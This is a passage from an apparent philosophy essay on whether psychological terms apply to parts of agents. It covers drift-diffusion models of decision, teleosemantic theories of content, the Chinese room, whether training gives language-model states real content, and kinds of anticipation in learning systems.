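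Balderas Rosas answers the ontological dilemma by saying that psychological and mechanical descriptions concern the same kind of thing. Psychological descriptions pick out patterns in what a whole system does in its surroundings, and mechanical ones describe the functions of its parts. She uses Dennett's example of a chess program whose designer said that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The program has no rule for this. The tendency results from the interaction of its rules, so the description fits the program's play without requiring anything beyond those rules.

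Her answer to the dilemma of predication resembles Fodor's view that the little men are temporary stand-ins. In this kind of research, psychological words are technical terms that specify a task or label a part whose mechanism nobody yet understands.

These answers seem to work, but they concede a lot to Bennett and Hacker. If "decides" is a temporary label for a job, a part with this label does not decide in the sense that Ava does. Figdor has the opposite complaint, that if theorists can always say a part's memory or decision isn't a real one, no evidence could show that parts have the same capacities as wholes.

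### The literal reading

Figdor thinks that scientists who ascribe preferences or decisions to neurons generally mean it literally, and that we should take them at their word unless further research gives us reason not to. In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates* (2014), she compares two scientific reports. One says that four-month-old infants prefer to look at displays that move like a person walking. The other says that a certain type of neuron prefers inputs whose frequency resonates with its own oscillations. She argues that "prefers" means the same in both.

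Some verbs apply literally only to certain kinds of things. Only dancers literally pirouette, so a pirouetting planet is a metaphor, but planets and dancers both literally rotate. Figdor uses databases of English verbs to argue that common psychological verbs such as "prefer" are more like "rotate" than "pirouette".

She also tests for double meanings by combining two uses of a word in one sentence. "The child and the computer each had a cookie stored away" sounds like a pun, but "the infants and the neurons preferred different inputs" does not. This evidence seems weak, because "My aunt and my phone both remember my birthday" also sounds fairly natural without showing that the phone remembers the way the aunt does.

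Figdor's stronger argument is that if a mathematical model of decisions fits something well, that is evidence that it decides. In *2. The Evidence*, she compares this to a familiar argument for other minds. I know that my mental states cause my behaviour, and other people behave as I do, so the best explanation is that they have mental states too. She thinks that anyone who accepts this argument should also accept that fruit flies make decisions if a model of our decisions fits them.

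### The drift-diffusion model

The model she has in mind is the drift-diffusion model. The tally of glimpses described earlier conveys the basic idea, but in the full model the evidence changes continuously. In a short time Δt, the evidence *x* changes by

Δ*x* = *v*Δ*t* + *s*√Δ*t* · *ε*

Here *v* is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence for the right answer builds up, *s* is the amount of noise, and *ε* is a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evidence starts at 0, and the person decides when it reaches one of two bounds, *a* or −*a*. The total response time also includes the time it takes to see the image and press the key.

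Suppose Ava looks at a blurred picture of a house. She answers "house" if the evidence reaches 1 and "face" if it reaches −1. Let *v* and *s* both be 1, with time in seconds and steps of 0.1 seconds. The drift then adds 0.1 at each step, and the noise typically adds or subtracts about 0.3. If the noise is −0.3, −0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the evidence goes to −0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, and Ava correctly answers "house" after 0.6 seconds. If she had been in a hurry and used bounds of 0.5 and −0.5, she would have answered "face" after 0.2 seconds.

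Over many trials, the model gives

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*va*/*s*²))

average decision time = (*a*/*v*) · tanh(*va*/*s*²)

With *s* = 1, we get these results:

| Situation | Drift *v* | Bound *a* | Right answers | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava takes care | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Ava hurries | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| Ava takes care, but the picture is blurrier | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |

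Hurrying and blurring lead to equally many mistakes here, but researchers can distinguish them by the response times.

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, reviews tests of the model. The model correctly predicts that people become slower and less accurate when experimenters blur the images, and it also predicts the choices of monkeys and pigeons. DasGupta and colleagues trained fruit flies to choose the more concentrated of two samples of an odour. When the concentrations were more alike, the flies' drift rate and accuracy were lower. Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene took longer than normal flies to reach similar accuracy.

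Neuroscientists have also compared the model with the firing of neurons, often in the lateral intraparietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. In 2002, Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen reported on monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and answered with an eye movement. On average, neurons in this area increased their firing faster when the motion was clearer, but reached about the same rate just before the eyes moved, regardless of clarity. We would expect this if their firing rate corresponded to *x* and the final rate to a bound. But in 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues found that monkeys judged the dots about as well when this area was inactive, so its neurons may follow the decision without contributing much to it.

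### What a shared model shows

Drayson objects that the same model often fits quite different kinds of things. Equations for the flow of liquids also predict the flow of traffic, yet nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. She adds that researchers assumed that people make decisions and used the drift-diffusion model only to study how. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, similarly argues that we can learn from the model's success which processes are involved in a fly's decisions, but only if we have already granted that flies decide.

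Figdor accepts that other evidence can outweigh a good fit. If the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, she says, this would be some evidence that the water makes decisions, but scientists would have good reasons to reject that conclusion. Drayson thinks there may also be good reasons to reject it for flies. Other models of human decisions include steps such as identifying a goal and retrieving options from memory, and nobody has successfully applied these models to flies. Figdor replies that such models make an unrealistically sophisticated human thinker the standard for everything else. But Drayson points out that the drift-diffusion model also began as a model of people.

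Figdor's comparison with rotation seems to fail here. Rotating is just a way of moving, so anything that moves in that way rotates, but deciding may require more than reaching a bound. When a gambler makes small bets until he either goes broke or reaches his target, the amount in his purse drifts noisily between two bounds and follows much the same mathematics, but the purse doesn't decide anything.

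A further difficulty is that researchers use the model to explain Ava's choices and response times, but not any choices made by neurons. When they compare the model with neurons in a monkey, the firing rate corresponds to *x*, which is one quantity within a model of the monkey's choice. Even a perfect match would therefore suggest only that the neurons keep the tally when the monkey decides. To support the literal reading, we would need neurons that make choices of their own and a model that fits those choices. For neurons, Figdor relies mainly on a different model, one of learning, in which they anticipate and predict.

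### Personal and subpersonal explanations

According to a third reply to Bennett and Hacker, scientists can use psychological words for parts of an agent, but explanations of what people do are of a separate kind. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett distinguished the personal level of explanation, which deals with people and their sensations and activities, from the subpersonal level, which deals with brains and events in the nervous system. Hornsby's *Personal and Sub-Personal* (2000) defends this distinction and argues that Dennett later abandoned it.

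Suppose Ava gets on a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster. Her belief explains her action by showing why it made sense to her. Hornsby holds that no account of her neurons could reproduce this explanation, because it would leave out the person who has the reasons. The motion of a gas's molecules, by contrast, explains the same behaviour that the gas laws explain. A gas is a whole and its molecules are its parts, but neither acts for reasons, so the personal level involves more than being a whole. Bennett and Hacker also insist that their distinction between wholes and parts differs from the distinction between the personal level and lower levels, since a clock is a whole that keeps time by purely mechanical means.

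Hornsby argues against identifying Ava's attempt to raise her hand with an event in a bit of her brain. That bit of brain would have to move the hand either directly or indirectly. Moving it directly would be like moving a distant object by thought. Moving it indirectly would mean moving something else first, but Hornsby thinks an agent can do this only if it knows how the one thing affects the other, and bits of brain have no such knowledge.

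Physicalists can reply that the bit of brain is not an agent, so it needs no knowledge, just as the first domino in a row needs none to topple the last. Hornsby anticipates roughly this reply and says she aims to show that we lose sight of agency when we look only inside the brain. Her argument does show that a bit of brain is not itself an agent, but it leaves open whether events in the brain can explain why Ava's hand goes up.

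Hornsby accepts that subpersonal psychology can explain a great deal, including how people are able to move their arms, recognise faces or do sums. She also lets researchers treat a part as if it had beliefs. Her word processor, for example, behaves as if it believed she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, though it believes nothing. But statements about what people believe are often simply true. She adds that parts need not be less clever than people, since some parts of the visual system do in microseconds what would take a person years without a computer.

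*Beyond persons* (2008) extends the distinction about persons to any agent, whether or not it is rational or alive, so the distinction can apply to a delivery robot. The paper separates explanations of how an agent interacts with its surroundings from explanations of the physical or computational conditions that make that interaction possible. "It left early because it expected a queue" is an explanation of the first type, and an account of the lift table and the clock is one of the second.

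### Explaining a decision that no part makes

Hornsby is probably right that a description of Ava's neurons would not show whether it was reasonable for her to get on the bus, but it could show what her action depended on. If the sign had said "Wimbledon", different signals would have reached her brain and she would have stayed on the pavement. A complete account of her nervous system could cover this case and others like it without using the word "thinks". It could include every cause of her movements, though it would lack the standard of rationality that Davidson thought physical descriptions could not capture.

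Bennett and Hacker's thesis is even easier to combine with an explanation by parts, as their clock example shows. Suppose neuroscientists found that one group of Ava's neurons passes on noisy signals from her eyes, another adds them up, and a third starts the key press when the total reaches a bound. No group would see a house or decide anything. But if we could also say what makes the signals evidence of a house, the three groups together would explain why Ava decided on "house", why it took her 0.6 seconds, and why she would have been wrong if she had hurried. If Figdor then persuaded everyone that the second group also decides, the explanation would stay the same.

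## Interpretation built from parts that do not understand

The explanations of Ava's decision and of the reception desk program both left out what makes a state be about houses or parcels. To explain this without assuming a part that already interprets, a reductionist has to show how parts that interpret nothing can together interpret something.

Interpreting is taking one thing to stand for another, in a way that can be mistaken. Suppose rain smudges a label marked "Room 17", and the delivery robot takes the marks to stand for Room 12. The robot then goes to the wrong room because it has misread the label. The robot also has a bumper switch that stops the motors when pressed. If all we can say about the switch is that pressure closes it, then no press counts as a mistake, whether it comes from a wall or a cushion, and the switch is responding to pressure without interpreting it.

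If a state inside the robot stood for whatever causes it, the robot could not have misread the label, for the same reason that, on Carnap's proposal, Karl could not have been wrong about the fox. The main attempt to explain how such mistakes are possible is a family of theories called teleosemantics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys.

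### Functions and mistakes

Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state is about depends on the functions of the parts that produce or use it. In most of these theories, a part's function is what earlier parts of its kind did that explains why such parts still exist. Past hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce, so the function of hearts is to pump. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because the noise didn't help animals survive. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, so it is failing at something even though nobody gave it a task. Learning can also create functions, for example when an animal keeps doing something because it worked before.

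In Cummins's functional analysis, a part's function is what it contributes to an ability of the whole. At least on the simplest version of this analysis, a heart that contributes nothing has no function, so it cannot malfunction.

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from the information that states carry. He said that a state indicates a condition if, in the right surroundings, the state never occurs without that condition. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop doing so if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began ringing them too. By this definition, a state cannot indicate something false. To allow for mistakes, Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, because a state can fail to perform its function.

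Dretske tested this on sea bacteria that need surroundings without oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into the mud, where there is little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards into water where the oxygen kills them. The magnets have then misrepresented where the safe mud is if their function is to indicate that, but not if their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske thought both descriptions of the function were plausible. He then suggested that a state has a definite content only in a creature that can learn any number of new signs of the same thing. He later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement. It would have denied content to senses that work without learning.

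In Ruth Millikan's version, a producer sends a signal and a consumer responds to it. Natural selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. The signal's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains why such consumers exist.

The producer and the consumer can be separate animals. A beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers nearby dive. The splash means that there is danger at that place and time, because diving at a splash helped beavers survive in the past only when there was such danger. A splash when there is no danger is therefore false, however often it happens.

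One rule can cover many signals. In the honeybee's dance, the length and direction of one part correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. The rule gives meaning even to a dance that no bee has performed before, so a signal can have content without a history of its own.

### What the frog's signal means

The standard test case is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Its visual system produces a signal, which its prey-catching system uses to aim the tongue. The signal could mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or just that there is something small, dark and moving.

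For Millikan, the signal means food. The prey-catching system exists because it fed past frogs, and it fed them only when there was food where they snapped. This doesn't require the signal to be reliable. Suppose a snap uses 1 unit of energy and a meal provides 10. If a fraction *p* of snaps catch food, the average gain per snap is 10*p* − 1, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.1. Selection could then favour frogs that snap at every speck even if four specks in five are dirt, and the signal would still mean food although it was false 80 per cent of the time.

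On Dretske's strict definition, the signal could not indicate food in such a pond, because it often occurs when no food is present. It could indicate food only in a pond where every speck was food. But there it would indicate food by indicating a small dark thing, and selection would have favoured indicating both, as with the bacteria.

Karen Neander developed Dretske's approach by replacing guaranteed indication with causation. On her account, if a sensory system has the function of producing a state in response to something, the state represents that thing. The frog's eye is sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrition, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So the eye's signal means that something small, dark and moving is present. It doesn't mean that a certain pattern of light has reached the eye, because the visual system responds to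 the light as a means of responding to the object.

Nicholas Agar combines the two answers into "small, dark, moving food". Manolo Martínez argues that the content is the natural kind, something like "fly", that explains why those properties so often go together. The answers differ on when the frog is wrong. In the table, the pellet is small and dark, the beetle is small, dark and edible, and the worm is large, pale and edible. All three are moving, and the frog produces its signal for each, though it responds to the worm because of brain damage.

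| What the signal means | Pellet | Beetle | Worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food (Millikan) | false | true | true |
| Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | true | true | false |
| Small, dark, moving food (Agar) | false | true | false |
| A fly (Martínez) | false | false | false |

Fodor objected that evolutionary history can't decide whether a frog's brain represents flies or small dark things. If all the small dark things in a pond were flies and all the flies were small dark things, snapping at flies would be just as useful as snapping at small dark things. Teleosemanticists reply that selection depends on causes. A heart always thumps when it pumps, for example, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts. This reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because detecting small dark things and swallowing food both helped keep frogs alive.

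Millikan's answer may also make the signal's content too specific. Snapping at an infected fly, or while a crow stood nearby, would not have helped a frog, so perhaps the signal means "food that is not infected, with no crow about". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system picks up no information about infections or crows. This seems reasonable, but it makes content depend partly on what the producer can detect, which brings her view closer to Dretske's.

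Paul Pietroski's example of imaginary creatures called kimu sharpens the disagreement. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way, and she accepts this result. But a kimu would happily walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and might not even recognise a snorf. On Neander's theory, the state means red, which fits better with what the kimu can tell apart.

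The rival answers may partly serve different purposes. Neander's helps explain how the frog's vision works, and Millikan's helps explain why snapping keeps frogs alive. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports an apparent consensus that no earlier attempt to solve the problem is convincing. Dennett thinks the indeterminacy is harmless. Bergman argues that it is like vagueness, and that there are good reasons to think it doesn't extend to human beliefs. A reductionist can accept indeterminacy in frogs, since even an indeterminate signal is about something in front of the frog. But Ava can believe that something is a fly without believing that it is food, so the reductionist still has to explain how her states come to be more definite than the frog's.

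### A creature with no history

In 1987 Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance and forming an exact physical copy of him. His friends would find this creature, Swampman, as witty as the original. But neither selection nor learning shaped Swampman's parts, so according to standard teleosemantic theories they have no functions, and he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions. Many people find this conclusion very hard to accept.

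Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining a junkyard storm that happens to assemble a copy of his old Tercel. The copy's "fuel gauge" does not move as the tank empties, but it isn't broken, because nobody designed it to do anything. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out that one can accept this about the gauge without accepting the conclusion about Swampman. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that is a state with content.

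Millikan and Neander compare content with water. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, but such water was impossible because water is H₂O. Likewise, if having content is having the right history, a Swampman with beliefs is impossible even though we can imagine one. Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have beliefs, and says that teleosemantics describes only what content is in the actual world. Schulte objects that this gives up the reduction. He seems right if the aim was reduction by identity, because having a belief can't be the same as having a certain kind of history if one could occur without the other.

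Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base functions on how an organism maintains itself now, rather than on its history. The heart's function is to pump because the liver, lungs and veins need its pumping to maintain themselves, and the heart needs them. They extend this to behaviour, where a habit helps maintain itself because acting on it strengthens it. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but when habits form a network and depend on one another, an action can help or harm the whole network. This gives a standard for error that doesn't refer to ancestors.

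On such an account, Swampman's heart would have a function from its first beat, because the rest of his body would depend on it. But Barandiaran and Rama mainly explain what makes behaviour succeed or fail, and leave the question of content open to different theories. We could not tell from their account of function alone whether the frog's signal means food or a dark speck.

A compromise view still requires some history, but very little. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea to argue that a system with no past can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. On this view, Swampman would start with no beliefs but might soon have some.

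### Whether holism returns

In Millikan's theory, the content of the frog's signal depends on the function of the prey-catching system, which in turn depends on what keeps the whole frog alive, so someone who studied only the visual system could not work out what the signal means. In Barandiaran and Rama's account, functions depend even more on the whole, since each part has its function because of all the others. Shea does not require a separate producer and consumer of a signal, so that his theory can cover systems that don't divide cleanly into subsystems.

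This is organisational holism, and it is compatible with reduction by explanation. We can describe what keeps a frog alive without saying what any of its states are about, so the explanation isn't circular. But the explanation has to cover how the parts serve the whole and, in most versions, how the parts came to be there.

Attitude holism returns only with more complicated creatures. In Papineau's theory, a desire is for the result that led selection or learning to favour it, and the content of a belief is the condition that guarantees the success of actions based on it. If Ava wants food and goes to the fridge, she believes that there is food in it. But she also relies on a belief about where the fridge is, and she gets her food only if both beliefs are true. Papineau therefore finds the success conditions of whole sets of beliefs and compares sets that share a member. For example, when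 Ava goes to put milk away, she relies on the same belief about the fridge's location, but not on the belief that there is food inside. Comparing the two trips lets us separate the beliefs. As in Lewis's method, we interpret the beliefs together, without starting from any mental words.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that teleosemantics explains why a state has one content and not another only within a system that is already suitably organised, and doesn't explain how such organisation arises. Biologists might explain how the frog's organisation arose by describing how its eyes, nerves and tongue evolved, and the objection doesn't show that they would have to mention content.

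Teleosemantics can also be consistent with the whole-agent thesis. The theory assigns content to signals inside the frog, but it doesn't require the visual system to interpret anything as food, and if anything does so, it is the frog.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that no arrangement of symbol-handling parts could understand anything comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. The philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, and Searle can identify the symbols "entirely by their shapes". People outside pass in questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument is roughly this:

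1. A computer that answers questions in Chinese does so by running a program, which deals with symbols only by their shapes.
2. Searle could run the same program by hand.
3. He would still not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this narrow conclusion from a broader one Searle also drew, that human minds are not computational systems and must result from biological processes.

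According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system that answers the questions. The system also includes the rule book, the paper and the stored symbols, and it may understand Chinese even if he does not. Similarly, the comparer in the reception desk program doesn't understand questions, but this doesn't show whether the program as a whole does.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he would still not understand a word of Chinese.

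This answer relies on a different inference, that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing within him does. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks. Suppose he memorises the reception desk program in a code he can't read. If someone asks him in code which room got more parcels in May, he works through the rules and produces the code for "Room 12", but if they ask in English, he says he has no idea. The totals are in his memory and determine his coded answer, but he can't use them for anything else. In the same way, a system that understands Chinese might be running in his head even though he doesn't understand any.

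Searle thought this absurd. The rejoinder shows only that we can't find out whether the system understands by asking the man who runs the program.

If teleosemantics is right, the answer depends on facts that the thought experiment leaves out. The rules don't determine what the symbols are about, just as the comparer's circuit doesn't determine whether it is comparing parcels or biscuits. A teleosemanticist can accept Searle's narrow conclusion, because a program with no suitable history or connection to the world would be in Swampman's position. His broader conclusion doesn't follow, because processes outside biology might provide the right history.

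### Derived and original intentionality

The words "Room 12" on a parcel are about a room only because the sender meant them that way and other people read them so. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, and they call intentionality original if it doesn't derive from any other. If all intentionality were derived, there would be a regress like that of the viewer inside the viewer, so a reductionist has to explain the original kind.

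The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that functions that depend on intentions can't explain original intentionality. A trackpad, for example, has the function of moving a cursor because designers or users intend it to. The robot's label reader seems to be similar. If its states are about rooms because an engineer wanted them to be, their content is only derived.

Derived meaning need not depend on a reader. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of ants whose tracks happen to form words in the sand. The tracks have meaning only because someone reads them. A sentence that Ava speaks gets its meaning from her thoughts and keeps it even if everyone who hears it misunderstands. The paper calls such meaning intrinsic, although it derives from other states.

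### Whether training gives a network functions

These distinctions apply to a current dispute about large language models. Such a model is a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) that learns to produce text. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further, often by having people compare pairs of answers and adjusting the network to make answers like the preferred ones more probable.

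Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023, since revised) argue that states inside such a network can be about things in the world. A state must carry information about something, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and some process must have selected the state because it carries that information. Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text, much as most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting words seems to be a task about words rather than about the things they describe.

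Suppose a model learns from text in which the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney" 60 per cent of the time and "Canberra" 40 per cent. Pre-training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If it gives "Sydney" the probability *q* and "Canberra" the rest, the average penalty is

−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*),

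which is lowest when *q* is 0.6. The penalty there is about 0.67. A model that favoured the truth and gave "Canberra" 90 per cent would have a penalty of about 1.42, so training would push it back towards "Sydney". In general, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues, pre-training selects for probable continuations. These are often true, but the training doesn't favour them because they are true. Later training can count against false or incoherent answers because they are false or incoherent.

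Coelho Mollo and Millière also rest their main argument on this later training. If people prefer the more accurate of two answers, training strengthens states in the network that help it give accurate answers, and those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. A model that still makes mistakes can have such states, just as the frog's signal can mean food and usually be false. They think pre-training can have this effect only in limited areas. For example, a network that learns to predict moves in a board game may come to track the pieces' positions because this helps it predict.

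*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, disputes both parts of this. It concludes that pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects their states towards what people believe, not towards the world. The second point is the frog's problem again. If the people who compare the answers think that Sydney is the capital, training will strengthen "Sydney". Popular beliefs are usually true, just as dark specks in the pond are usually flies, but training rewards answers that match those beliefs even when they are false. The objection is weaker when the reward doesn't depend on human opinion. For example, developers also train models to write programs by running the programs and checking the results, so a program that crashes fails regardless of what anyone believes about it.

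*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) takes a third position, in which function doesn't depend on the history of training. It proposes that an AI system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a component's function is whatever it contributes to that, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasted well in seawater because certain minerals in it formed plates that resist cracking. On this view, forming the plates was the minerals' function, even though the Romans knew nothing about it. The proposal allows for mistakes, since a component can fail to make its contribution. It also suits researchers who study networks to predict how they will fail in their present use and have little interest in what training once rewarded.

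If functions come from people's intentions, however, the content of a network's states is derived from those intentions and could change without any change in the network. A state might represent facts about Australia while people use the model to answer questions, and stop representing them when people use it only to write fantasy novels. It would be strange for a belief's content to change in this way, although it is acceptable for a parcel label's.

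Others doubt that any such function would be enough. Cojocariu (2023) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that organisms are connected to the world through encounters that matter to them, and that language coordinates with this connection but cannot create it. Commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from an ordinary feedback controller, since people adjust both until they judge the behavior successful.

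This shows that humans decide which behaviour to reward, not that the resulting content is derived. Breeders decided which sheepdogs should have puppies, but nobody thinks a sheepdog's perception of a sheep gets its content from the breeder. Whether content is derived seems to depend on whether the state persists because it carried information that led to success, no matter who chose what counted as success. By this standard, the delivery robot's label reader has merely derived content if an engineer wrote down which shapes count as a "12". If training shaped the reader by strengthening states that led to successful deliveries and weakening those that sent parcels to the wrong room, there is a better case that it misread the smudged label in its own right.

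## Anticipation, from prediction errors to models of the future

The smudged label was in front of the delivery robot when the robot misread it. But when the robot sets off at 11.15 to avoid the 11.30 queue for the lift, there is no queue yet, so something already inside the robot must cause the early start. People use "anticipation" for several different causes of this kind. We can distinguish them by imagining three robots that all leave at 11.15 and reach Room 12 before noon.

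The habit robot starts its motors when its clock shows 11.15. Training strengthened this response because runs that began at 11.15 ended in success, but the robot stores nothing about what comes next. The scoring robot stores a numerical estimate of how much success will follow each departure time, and it picks the time with the highest estimate. The forecasting robot uses a map and a table of lift queues to work out what would happen if it left at 11.15 or at 11.30, and it picks the departure that gets the parcel there by noon.

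People in the corridor would probably say that all three robots anticipated the queue, but the robots behave differently when something changes. Suppose the building's manager announces that from today the queue will start at 11.10. The forecasting robot can change its table and leave at 10.50 the same morning. The scoring robot has nowhere to store this information, so it leaves at 11.15, arrives late, and only then lowers its number for 11.15. The habit robot keeps leaving at 11.15 until someone retrains it. Only the forecasting robot has a state that is about the queue. In the scoring robot, a low number for 11.30 could equally result from a locked door or a wet floor.

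### Learning from the next prediction

The scoring robot could get its numbers by temporal-difference learning, a method that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. Whenever the robot passes from one situation to the next, it adjusts its estimate for the situation it has just left:

new estimate = old estimate + fraction × (reward + next estimate − old estimate)

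The part in brackets is the prediction error. Many versions also count later rewards for less, which this example leaves out.

Let A be leaving the depot at 11.15 and B be entering an empty lift. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it then delivers the parcel on time. Both estimates start at 0, and the fraction is 0.5. On the first run, neither estimate changes when the robot passes from A to B, because there is no reward yet and both are 0. When it delivers the parcel, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the estimate for B rises to 0.5. On the second run, the estimate for A also rises, by 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 − 0) = 0.25.

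| After run | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Both estimates get closer to 1 with further runs. Each estimate only moves towards the next one, so over many runs the effect of the reward spreads back to the earliest sign of it. The robot never has to look ahead from the depot to the delivery, or remember at the delivery when it left.

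Suppose someone closes Room 12 for good before the fourth run, so there is no reward. The scoring robot's estimate for B falls to 0.4375, but its estimate for A rises to 0.6875, because it updated A on entering the lift, when the estimate for B was still 0.875. It therefore rates the trip more highly after a failed run. A forecasting robot that was told Room 12 had closed would give up the trip at once.

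### One rule for an animal and for a part of it

In 1981 Sutton and Barto used an early version of this rule to model conditioning in animals. If a rabbit repeatedly hears a tone just before a puff of air hits its eye, it starts to blink at the tone, before the puff arrives. Sutton and Barto's model was a single element, loosely based on a nerve cell, with several input lines and one output. At first only a pulse on the "puff" line makes the element fire. If a pulse on the "tone" line regularly comes first, the element learns to fire at the tone pulse.

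The same equations fit the rabbit and the element because they involve only the order and strength of the signals, some adjustable connections and the strength of the response, with no term for ears, eyelids or what anything expects. Simple parts could therefore carry out the rule, since they only have to store, subtract and multiply numbers.

Figdor relies on this model when she says that neurons literally anticipate. Her case is stronger here than with the drift-diffusion model, which researchers fitted to the choices of whole animals, because Sutton and Barto's model describes the element's own inputs and response. But the element anticipates only in the way the habit robot does. It would learn in the same way if the second input line signalled food, so nothing in it is about air puffs in particular. Someone who holds the whole-agent thesis can accept that a neuron responds early and still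 say that only the rabbit expects a puff.

### Expectations and goals

A device can store an expectation without having the expected result as its goal. *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (Castelfranchi, 2022) distinguishes two ways in which an expected result can guide behaviour. In an anticipatory classifier, a condition triggers an action together with an expectation of what the action will bring about. A driver who brakes out of habit, for example, expects the car to slow down. If it does, the link between condition and action gets stronger. The expectation helps maintain the habit but plays no part in choosing the action.

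With a true goal, the order is reversed. The system first compares the goal with the world, and looks for an action only if the two don't match. A thermostat's dial setting serves as such a goal even though the thermostat forecasts nothing, so having a goal and predicting the future are separate abilities. The forecasting robot has both. Castelfranchi also describes a case with neither, which he calls a mere function. An effect of the agent's behaviour explains why the behaviour persists, but the agent doesn't represent that effect. The habit robot's avoidance of the queue is a function of this kind.

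The same action can be deliberate at one time and automatic at another. Learner drivers decide to stop at a red light, while experienced drivers stop automatically. But if an ambulance with its siren on is behind them, experienced drivers have to decide again.

Castelfranchi suggests that the distinction also explains some behaviour that looks secretly calculated. A man with social anxiety may keep avoiding parties because doing so brings relief. On Castelfranchi's account, the relief confirms an expectation and strengthens the habit, without the man unconsciously weighing relief against company. His actual goal may be to see his friends. This is a conjecture about people, but we could certainly build a machine that worked this way, and anyone who inferred its goals from the results it regularly obtained would be wrong about them.

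### Emulators

The philosopher Rick Grush argues that brains contain emulators, which are inner models of the body and its surroundings. Such models would solve a problem that Liu (2012) describes in *Intentionality of Strong Anticipation in Motor Behaviors*. Sensory signals take time to arrive, so a brain that relied on them alone would often correct errors that no longer existed.

Suppose Ava's hand is 8 centimetres short of a cup, and at each step her brain moves the hand by half the distance she sees. If she always sees the current distance, it shrinks to 4, 2 and then 1 centimetre. But if everything she sees after the first step is one step old, the hand moves 4 centimetres, then another 4 because she still sees 8, and then 2 more because she now sees 4, which takes it 2 centimetres past the cup.

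An emulator avoids this. Ava's brain sends each command to her muscles and a copy to the emulator. The emulator starts with a distance of 8 centimetres, subtracts the 4 centimetres that the hand is about to move, and immediately supplies the new distance of 4. When the report from the eyes arrives, the brain can use it to correct the emulator. In this example, the emulator only needs to store a number and subtract from it.

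Grush thinks an emulator represents the body because it can stand in for the body. If the brain holds back the commands to the muscles but still sends copies to the emulator, Ava can find out what a movement would lead to without making it. The forecasting robot uses its lift table in the same way.

Liu replies that anticipation doesn't depend on inner models. A baseball player can catch a high ball by running so that the ball seems to stay at a fixed point in view. The player ends up where the ball lands without working out its path, whereas the cat in the 1943 analysis extrapolates the mouse's path. Liu thinks inner models only make such behaviour more efficient. In Liu's example, a shooter who hits the target once in ten attempts gets a coach, who simulates ten shots and has the shooter copy the best. Liu says the shooter will then hit the target every time. But if the shots are independent,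 the chance that at least one of the ten simulated shots hits is only 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, which is still a big improvement on 10 per cent.

Liu is right that some behaviour that seems to need a forecast does not need one. But besides saving time, an inner model can let an agent avoid a harmful mistake without making it first. The forecasting robot can reject a route down a flight of stairs without ever having fallen, whereas the scoring robot has to fall at least once before it learns to avoid that route.

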